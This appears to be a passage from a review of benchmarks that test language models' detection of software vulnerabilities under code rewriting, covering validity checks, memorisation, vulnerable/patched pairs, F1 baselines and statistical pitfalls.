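Rao and colleagues' checks show how often a language model gets such rewriting wrong. Each variant had to compile or, for Python, pass a syntax check, and at least two of three other language models had to agree that it behaved like the original. People then read all the variants that had passed and found errors in four of the 20 Java files and in up to three of the 20 files in each other language group. None of these files had vulnerability labels, so Rao and colleagues did not have to check whether a flaw had survived.

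*RUSTMIZAN* has the comparison that the StarCoder experiment lacks. The researchers took three small open models and deliberately trained them on the clean programs and their answers, then tested them with and without this training. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| | Clean | Neutral changes | Rust-specific changes | Misleading changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line F1 without the training | 6.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
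| Line F1 with the training | 78.7 | 7.5 | 58.8 | 1.8 |
| Function F1 with the training | 82.1 | 61.4 | 82.0 | 50.0 |

The neutral changes removed almost all of the model's advantage in finding vulnerable lines, but not its memory of the programs. It still found many of the vulnerable functions, and even after the misleading changes it correctly classified 100% of the programs as vulnerable or patched. Its line scores probably fell sharply because the line numbers it had memorised no longer matched the code. Rewriting the code therefore protects this benchmark's line scores from memorisation much better than its detection scores.

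This also weakens the finding that the four larger models showed no clear sign of memorisation, since that finding rests on how little their line F1 changed. A model trained on a public security notice would be more likely to have memorised the faulty function and the cause than the exact line numbers. In one run, Gemini recalled a vulnerability's official number and the affected version, although the prompt contained neither.

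The researchers publish the clean programs and the rewriting tool, but not the rewritten programs, so that others can generate new variants that no model has trained on.

### Six checks and the errors they leave

| Check | What a pass shows | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety by construction | The rule preserves behaviour on every input | Mistakes in the rule or in the software that applies it |
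| Compilation | The code is valid and its names match up | Almost any change in behaviour |
| The project's tests | Results are the same on the inputs developers chose | Changes on inputs that trigger the flaw |
| Comparison on fuzzed inputs | Outputs are the same on many unusual inputs | Changes in code that the inputs never reach |
| PoC replay | At least one input still triggers a flaw | New flaws, and other inputs that no longer work |
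| Manual review | A reader found no difference | Differences the reader overlooked |

Safety by construction is the strongest of these when available, because it covers every input. It is easy for comments, which do not run, but hard for changes across a whole repository, where a line's effect may depend on distant code. Zhu and colleagues list it as a problem for future work.

Even a correct proof that a rule preserves a program's defined behaviour may not show whether a memory flaw survives. C leaves the result of an out-of-bounds write undefined, so the rule can preserve all defined behaviour and still change what lies next to the buffer in memory. An input that used to crash the program might then overwrite something harmless.

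The other five checks apply to individual variants, and the table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest. Compilation catches broken references, which are common when a tool renames something used in several files. It is a stricter test in Rust than in C, and Python has no equivalent step that catches most of these errors.

Zhu and colleagues used all five. They rebuilt each variant and ran the project's tests. They also fuzzed the original program for 48 hours, running it automatically on many generated inputs, and saved the inputs and outputs. They then ran the variant on the same inputs and kept it only if the outputs matched. If a check failed, they gave the errors to the language model and had it try again. They acknowledge that matching outputs do not prove that two programs are equivalent.

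PoC replay is the only automated check of the five that tests the vulnerability directly. When Zhu and colleagues combined refactorings, they replayed the PoC after each step to see which one, if any, removed the vulnerability. Honarvar and colleagues used golden solutions for a similar purpose with puzzles.

A replayed PoC is only one member of *T′*, so it cannot show whether the other inputs still work. It could also crash the variant because of a new flaw. Comparing the type and location of the crash before and after the rewrite would reveal many such cases.

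### How many flaws a rewrite can remove

In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 40 JavaScript applications with each of three tools, then replayed proof-of-concept exploits on the rewritten versions. The exploits still triggered the vulnerabilities in all 40 applications for one tool, 37 for another and 33 for the third.

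A benchmark builder who skipped this step could mistake missing flaws for failures by the model. Suppose a model finds a share *d* of the flaws in clean code, and a rewrite removes a share *r* of the flaws but makes the rest no harder to find. The measured detection rate falls from *d* to *d*(1 − *r*). If *d* is 80% and *r* is 7/40, or 17.5%, the rate falls to

0.80 × (1 − 0.175) = 66%.

A model that had made no new mistakes would show a drop of 14 percentage points on the benchmark. That is larger than many of the effects researchers attribute to perturbation. Li and colleagues' study does not describe any PoC replay, so some of its lost detections could have the same cause.

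The flaw can still be present when the PoC fails. The rewrite may have broken unrelated code that the input has to pass through, or a slightly different input might still work. It is safest to discard any variant whose PoC fails, because its label is no longer reliable.

### What manual review found

Zhu and colleagues also read every change in 63 variants, made by applying each of their 21 refactorings to three projects. They traced the callers of each modified function and checked whether the changes affected which code could run, which values reached later steps, or whether parallel parts of the program could block each other.

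They judged 58 of the 63 variants equivalent to the original. The other five changed how the program handles `NULL`, the value C uses for a missing pointer. One of the five is the c-blosc2 variant that selects a default compressor instead of crashing when the name is missing:

```c
compname = (compname != NULL) ? compname : BLOSC_BLOSCLZ_COMPNAME;
```

Accepting this change is reasonable for the recorded flaw, which does not involve a missing name. But the rewrite removed a way to crash the program, and neither the project's tests nor the 48 hours of fuzzing led to its rejection. Fuzzing probably could not expose the change, since fuzzed inputs supply the data the program reads, not the arguments one function passes to another. If the missing name had been the recorded vulnerability, replaying its PoC would have revealed the change.

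The review covered about one in six of the 372 variants that Zhu and colleagues list. The variants for each refactoring come from 17 or 18 projects, which fits the ten tasks their main experiment appears to have used plus the eight in their follow-up. If the three reviewed projects were typical, about 30 of the 372 variants would contain a difference of this kind.

The 63 variants were also a lot to read, with roughly 95,000 changed lines going by the median size of each refactoring. The researchers do not say how many people read them or how often the readers disagreed, so the 58 variants may include differences that nobody noticed.

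### Locked lines and removed hints

A builder can also protect the flaw before the rewriting starts. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could still explain a vulnerability after its code had changed. It used 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small programs with deliberate flaws. Two of the researchers marked the lines that cause each flaw, and the rewriting had to leave those lines unchanged.

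Locking the faulty line prevents a rewrite from repairing it directly, but a new check elsewhere could still make the line unreachable, or a larger buffer could make it harmless. Lu and colleagues therefore also compiled each variant, and two of the researchers independently checked that it behaved the same as the original. Five of the 100 variants failed and needed correction.

Locking also makes the test easier in one respect, because the most important lines never change. A model that had memorised a Juliet program could still recognise them. The text matching in *RUSTMIZAN* has a similar effect, since it works only if a structural change leaves the text of the vulnerable line intact.

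Many Juliet programs contain hints that reveal the vulnerable code, such as `/* FLAW */` comments, function names and printed messages. Lu and colleagues removed or replaced these hints before applying 26 transformations modelled on those of Rao and colleagues. If hints remain only in the clean version, a model may score lower on the variant simply because the hints are missing.

The clean programs in *RUSTMIZAN* keep their comments, some of which name the vulnerability that a patch fixed, but the tool deletes all comments from the variants. Comparing the two therefore also measures the effect of losing these hints. That effect was probably small, since neutral changes hardly altered the average line F1.

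Across ten models, the average reasoning F1 in Lu and colleagues' test fell from 53.5 to 26.8 with a plain prompt. In this score, a flaw counts as found only if the model also gives the right cause. But the recall scores suggest a problem with the labels. Most are multiples of 1/50 for the original programs and 1/52 for the rewritten ones, which implies 50 vulnerable programs before the rewriting and 52 after it. Either the two sets do not match program for program, or two labels changed. Lu and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is too small to account for the drop in F1.

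They chose Juliet because real vulnerabilities often span several functions and need complicated builds, so automatic rewriting could change them without anyone noticing. They acknowledge that results from Juliet's simple programs may not carry over to real software.

### Patched samples and decoys

If a benchmark includes patched samples, they need checking too. A patch is often a single added condition, and a rewrite that drops it or moves it below the dangerous operation brings the flaw back. The PoC should trigger the flaw in the vulnerable variant but not in the patched one.

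That check is weaker for patched code, because one input can prove that a program is vulnerable, but a program can handle any number of inputs safely and still have the flaw. Ordinary tests are more useful here, because developers often add a test for the flaw when they fix it.

The original patch may also be incomplete. *RUSTMIZAN* labels all patched code as safe, which assumes that each patch worked and that the program has no other flaws. The researchers checked two of the patches with analysis tools. Kani, which can check every possible input up to a set limit, found an out-of-bounds write in one vulnerable program and confirmed that the patch had removed it.

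The other tool, RAPx, found code that releases the same memory twice. After the patch, it no longer reported the problem in normal runs, but it still warned that the memory could be released twice if an error interrupted the program before the fix ran. If the warning is right, the patched program is still vulnerable, and a model that labels it vulnerable loses marks for a correct answer. Both checks used clean programs, so they do not show whether the patches still work after the programs are rewritten.

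Decoys need the same checks, to make sure that none of them is a real flaw. One block that the *RUSTMIZAN* tool inserts contains an out-of-bounds write, in a loop that runs to twice the length of its buffer. The block is harmless only because the line above it tells the compiler to include the code on systems that are both Unix and Windows. No such system exists, so the compiler always leaves the block out, and a successful compilation shows little more than that the block's syntax is valid.

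If a model lists the lines in this block, its line F1 falls, even though it has found a genuine mistake in code that can never run. The researchers attribute the 5.6-point drop under misleading changes to false comments and reassuring names, but some of the drop may come from models reporting the inserted code. Counting how many of the wrongly reported lines are inside the inserted blocks would show how much.

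## Vulnerable and patched pairs, and what a score measures

A model that calls every program vulnerable never changes its answer when someone rewrites the code, so on a benchmark of vulnerable samples it looks accurate and perfectly robust. To expose such a model, a benchmark also needs variants whose correct answer is different, and the simplest is a patched version of each sample. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, September 2026) reports tests of 68 models on such pairs. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, called both functions vulnerable in 98.9% of pairs and classified both correctly in 0.4%, yet its F1 score was 0.664, higher than that of Claude Opus 4.8.

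### Why flagging everything scores well

F1 combines precision, the share of a model's warnings that are right, with recall, the share of vulnerable functions it flags. If TP is the number of correct warnings, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed flaws, then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose a benchmark has 100 vulnerable functions and their 100 patched versions. A model that flags all 200 has 100 correct warnings, 100 false alarms and no misses, so its F1 is 200/300, or 0.667. A model that tosses a coin for each function has about 50 of each, for an F1 of 0.5. In general, a model that flags functions at random with probability *p* scores about

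F1 = 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*),

which rises with *p*. A model that can't tell vulnerable code from patched code therefore gets its best F1 by flagging everything.

The baseline is higher when vulnerable samples outnumber safe ones. If a share *π* of the samples is vulnerable, flagging every sample gives an F1 of 2*π*/(1 + *π*), which is 0.82 when the share is 70%. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without this baseline.

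### Four outcomes for each pair

A model can get a pair right by flagging only the vulnerable function, reverse it by flagging only the patched one, flag both, or clear both. Cichoń and Dmitruk report all four outcomes and a net score, the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed ones. A model that flags each function at random with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reverses it with the same probability, so its expected net score is zero for any *p*.

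The share of correct pairs doesn't have this property. Tossing a coin labels 25% of pairs correctly, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models got, but it also swaps the two labels in another 25%.

The net score also equals recall minus the false-positive rate, the share of patched functions that a model flags. Both rates include the pairs with both functions flagged, so subtracting one from the other leaves the correct pairs minus the reversed pairs. Readers can therefore calculate a net score for studies that report only the two rates.

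The main test used 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. Each model saw one function at a time and judged it three times, and the majority verdict counted. These are some of the results:

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score, in points | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.628 |
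| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.524 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.4% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.7% | −0.3 | 0.664 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have almost the same F1, but Grok got more than twice as many pairs right. Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Opus but reversed about six times as many, so its net score was lower. Seven of the models also have results on five other pair benchmarks. Across all 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 correlated at 0.86 with the share of pairs where the model flagged both functions, but at only 0.16 with the share it got right.

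For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% confidence interval for the net score included zero. Nearly all the models gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than independent guesses would. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdict depends on the text the two functions share. The score of a model that works this way may also drop little when code is lightly rewritten, because most of the text stays the same. A small drop on a perturbed benchmark can therefore be a sign of weakness.

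Problems with the test partly explain the low scores. Half of the pairs come from commits that supposedly fixed a flaw, and they were labelled from the commits alone, without running the code to reproduce the flaw. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, so even an expert couldn't classify them without seeing that code. Nobody measured how well people do on these pairs. The prompt also put the verdict before the explanation, so models without a separate reasoning stage had little chance to analyse the code first.

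The text does contain some usable information, however. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. When the two functions were about the same length, the classifier typically ranked the vulnerable one higher in 78% of pairs. In the six models where they compared the two methods, the models' own verdicts scored at most 57% on the full set of pairs. But the classifier mostly responded to code that patches add, and it did little better than chance where a patch had removed code. Patches usually add code, so the shorter function is the vulnerable one in 87.5% of pairs. A model given both functions together could often answer correctly by picking the shorter one, without understanding either.

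### Dangerous code that may never run

A patch is only one way to change the right answer. Li, Branco and colleagues (2025), in *SV-TrustEval-C*, started with 377 C files from the Juliet collection, each with a safe and an unsafe function. Their generator puts both kinds of code in one program and uses a condition to choose which runs. In simplified form:

```c
if (CONDITION) {
    unsafe_version();
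} else {
    safe_version();
}
```

The program has the flaw if the condition is always true and is safe if it is always false, with the rest of the text identical. A third kind of variant, called impaired, avoids the flaw only because it skips the work the program was supposed to do. A model that reacts only to the presence of dangerous code will give the same answer for all three.

The benchmark has 9,401 multiple-choice questions, and 3,748 of them ask which of the three kinds a variant is. Without worked examples, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did best of the 11 models, getting 45.2% of these right. GPT-4 Turbo got 41.6% and the others got between 32% and 37%, about what a model would get by choosing the same option every time. Two CodeLlama models may have done that when the prompt included worked examples, since both scored 34.61% and matched each other at every level of difficulty.

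On the original Juliet functions, both CodeLlama models and CodeQwen1.5 labelled all of the unsafe code vulnerable and classified none of the safe code correctly, which gives them a false-positive rate of 100%. Mixtral has the same rate, although it detected only 4% of the unsafe functions. The benchmark counts "do not know" as a false positive on safe code, so the rate does not distinguish models that flag everything from models that decline to answer.

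The same problem affects the largest drop in the study. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 66.3% of the simplest questions about which condition would fix a flaw, but only 0.6% after the generator added further branches that don't affect what the code does. Li, Branco and colleagues note that GPT-4 often chose "unknown" on this type of question, so caution may explain much of the drop. The 11 models tested, all now old, could write at most 50 tokens, which is too few to work through the branches.

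Li, Branco and colleagues also showed the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the safe and unsafe functions together. It got 86.2% of the pairs right, compared with 60.7% of functions shown separately. They suspect that the model had been trained on Juliet, which usually places the two versions side by side. On the generated variants, the score fell from 36.9% for separate functions to 12.3% for pairs. This drop is less dramatic than it looks, because a pair counts only if both answers are right. If the two answers were independent and each was right 36.9% of the time, both would be right 13.6% of the time.

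### Detectors trained on the wrong contrast

Training can teach a model to flag everything. Huang, Sun and colleagues (*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, January 2026) fine-tuned five open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on 24,747 vulnerable C and C++ functions, along with safe examples that were either the patched versions of those functions or unrelated functions. Some of the models learned to give only a verdict, and others also learned to write out their reasoning from explanations written by a larger model.

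The models that trained on unrelated code without reasoning scored an F1 of 78 to 84, out of 100, on more unrelated code. On patched pairs they scored 72 to 73, which still seems respectable. But about 57% of the functions in that test were vulnerable, going by the reported rates, so a model that flagged everything would also score about 73. They did almost exactly that, flagging 94% to 95% of the patched functions. These are the results on patched pairs for Qwen3-8B:

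| Safe code in training | Reasoning | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference, in points | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | No | 97.5% | 94.4% | 3.1 | 72.7 |
| Unrelated | Yes | 63.4% | 59.7% | 3.7 | 60.9 |
| Patched | No | 72.4% | 62.5% | 9.9 | 66.1 |
| Patched | Yes | 49.3% | 43.0% | 6.3 | 54.3 |

The version with the highest F1 was the worst at telling vulnerable code from patched code.

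Huang and colleagues then applied seven transformations to every test function, one at a time: renaming the parameters, renaming the function, and adding unreachable code, comments, spaces, line breaks or an unused function. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for models without reasoning. For models with reasoning, it mostly fell by no more than 1.1 points and sometimes rose. They conclude that learning to reason makes detectors more robust.

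The verdicts were more stable, but no more accurate at separating a flaw from its fix. When both training and testing used patched pairs, the reasoning version had a smaller gap between recall and false-positive rate for four of the five models. The drop in F1 is also ambiguous, because a lower flag rate alone could cause it. On balanced pairs, a model that flags functions at random would lose 3.5 points of F1 if its flag rate fell from 75% to 65%, even though it could never detect flaws in the first place. Recall and false-positive rates for the rewritten functions would show whether a model had become worse at detecting flaws or only flagged fewer functions.

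In a separate test on complete pairs, Qwen3-8B without reasoning also did better when the patch changed more of the function. Its recall was 7.6 points above its false-positive rate when the two functions were almost identical, and 28.2 points above it when they differed most. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that models partly rely on the amount of changed text, but acknowledge that a small patch is harder for anyone to spot. Wrong labels may also lower every score, since the only guarantee for the source datasets is that more than half of their labels are correct.

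### Smart contracts with telling names

Names in a benchmark can reveal the answer. In *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026) used 88 Solidity examples with a known defect and 88 nearly identical ones without it. The original file or function names often reveal which defect is present or absent. In May 2026, they reported results for 15 models on both the original code and a version with neutral names for contracts, functions, parameters and variables. Their research question also mentions comments, but they describe changing only names.

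Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe examples that a model does not flag. It equals one half plus half the net score, so a model that flags everything gets 0.5. Renaming lowered balanced accuracy by 0.078 on average.

| Model | Recall, original | Recall, renamed | False positives, original | False positives, renamed | Balanced accuracy, original | Balanced accuracy, renamed |
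|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 68% | 43% | 23% | 27% | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 64% | 37% | 21% | 21% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 60% | 28% | 51% | 29% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 26% | 35% | 19% | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Recall fell for every model. False alarms also fell sharply for Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-120B, perhaps because the original names had suggested the defect even in the safe examples. GPT-OSS-120B became slightly more accurate overall, and measuring recall alone would not have shown this.

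Scores fell after the renaming even though every model listed more issues in total, because fewer of those issues were the recorded defect, the only one that counted. The original names had indicated what to look for, so the drop shows how much those names had inflated the scores. It is weaker evidence of how much the models rely on the names programmers ordinarily choose.

A program matched the models' reports to the list of defects with 92% accuracy, so small differences between models mean little. Formatting also affected some results. In a test with a step-by-step prompt, 136 of GPT-OSS-120B's 176 answers were invalid. Susan and colleagues counted these as if the model had found nothing, which gave it a recall of 7% and a false-positive rate of 2%. This made the model look extremely cautious, although most of its output was simply unreadable.

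### Keeping only the samples a model got right

Researchers often test a perturbation only on samples that the model answered correctly in their clean version, since it can't lose an answer it never had. This can make a harmless change look damaging. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every sample, whatever the code looks like. A researcher runs it once on 100 clean samples, then renames a few variables, which makes no difference to this model, and runs it again. On average, the results are:

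| | Right on variant | Wrong on variant |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean version | 64 | 16 |
| Wrong on clean version | 16 | 4 |

If the researcher keeps only the 80 samples in the first row, the model fails on 16 of them, an apparent failure rate of 20%. The 16 samples that went from wrong to right are in the discarded row. Over all 100 samples, the model was right 80 times both before and after.

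The size of the error depends on how inconsistent the model is. If it answers sample *i* correctly with probability *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the perturbation does nothing, the apparent failure rate is

average of *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>*i*</sub>) / average of *a*<sub>*i*</sub>.

A model that always gets the same 80 samples right and the same 20 wrong would show no failures. GPT-4 was not that consistent in Ullah and colleagues' repeated runs. This error could affect their counts of correct answers lost after a change, and the four-language study's shares of clean detections lost under obfuscation. Choosing samples that a model got wrong instead makes a useless change look helpful. Thornton's selection bias was different because it came from adding some comments only to easier samples.

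### Repeated runs and paired differences

Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping all the samples and running the model several times on both versions of each. For each sample, they subtract the success rate on the variant from the rate on the clean version, then average the differences. Mahmud and colleagues' degradation formula does the same for agents. If a benchmark's builders have to leave out tasks that are too hard, they can use one set of runs to choose the tasks and a new set to measure both versions.

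A confidence interval shows whether the average difference could be due to chance. The bootstrap is one way to calculate it. This method randomly draws as many samples as the benchmark contains, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw has to keep both versions of a sample together, along with all variants made from the same original.

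For the model that is always 80% reliable, one run on each version of 100 samples gives a standard error of

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 5.7 percentage points,

so a harmless change could easily seem to raise or lower the score by ten points. Five runs on each version reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. More runs help less when a perturbation affects some samples much more than others, because the result then depends on which samples are in the benchmark.

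Cichoń and Dmitruk used paired intervals to compare models. They ranked seven models on each of six benchmarks, and only three of the 36 pairs of neighbouring models differed by more than chance could explain. They also tested GPT-5.2 on 90 pairs of vulnerable and patched code with limits of 1,024 and 32,768 output tokens. The higher limit raised the share of correct pairs by 2.2 percentage points, but the interval ran from a loss of 2.2 to a gain of 6.7, so the true effect could be in either direction.

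### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model can also flag the right function because of something harmless in it. In an example from Lu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled a C function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`. The real flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which the model described as good practice.

Correct verdicts often come with wrong reasoning. In a study first released in February 2026, Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 114 real vulnerabilities and their patched versions, and used GPT-5 to compare each explanation with the recorded cause. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with wrong reasoning. Every model reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. Scoring the reasoning also removes most of the advantage of flagging all code as vulnerable. With a plain prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1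 flagged over 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%.

To find out whether correct reasoning survives perturbation, they used simpler programs from Juliet, with the lines that cause each flaw locked during the rewriting. The average reasoning F1, which roughly halved with a plain prompt, fell much less when the prompt named the type of flaw to look for:

| Model | Plain prompt, original | Plain prompt, rewritten | Type named, original | Type named, rewritten |
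|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of ten models | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

On the same rewritten programs, Gemini's score rose from 22.9 to 80.0 when the prompt named the type of flaw. Gemini could evidently follow most of the rewritten code, so its main difficulty with the plain prompt was probably choosing which problem to report. If the original programs still had Juliet's telltale names and comments, naming the type would also have restored a hint that the rewriting had removed.

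Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model whose F1 score rose after the rewriting. Lu and colleagues found that it had recognised the inserted changes, and suggest that its training had prepared it for them. Its other figures point to a simpler explanation, which is that it flagged nearly every program as vulnerable. Recall rose from 52.0% to 78.8%, enough to raise F1 even though precision fell from 51.0% to 45.6%. Those figures imply about 49 false alarms on roughly 50 patched programs.

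These results show that models often stopped reasoning correctly after the code was rewritten, but they don't show whether correct verdicts were lost less often. The scores reported for the Juliet programs combine verdict and reasoning, so missing a flaw counts the same as finding it but explaining it wrongly. Separate scores would show how often a model still gave the right verdict after the rewriting but no longer gave the right reason for it.
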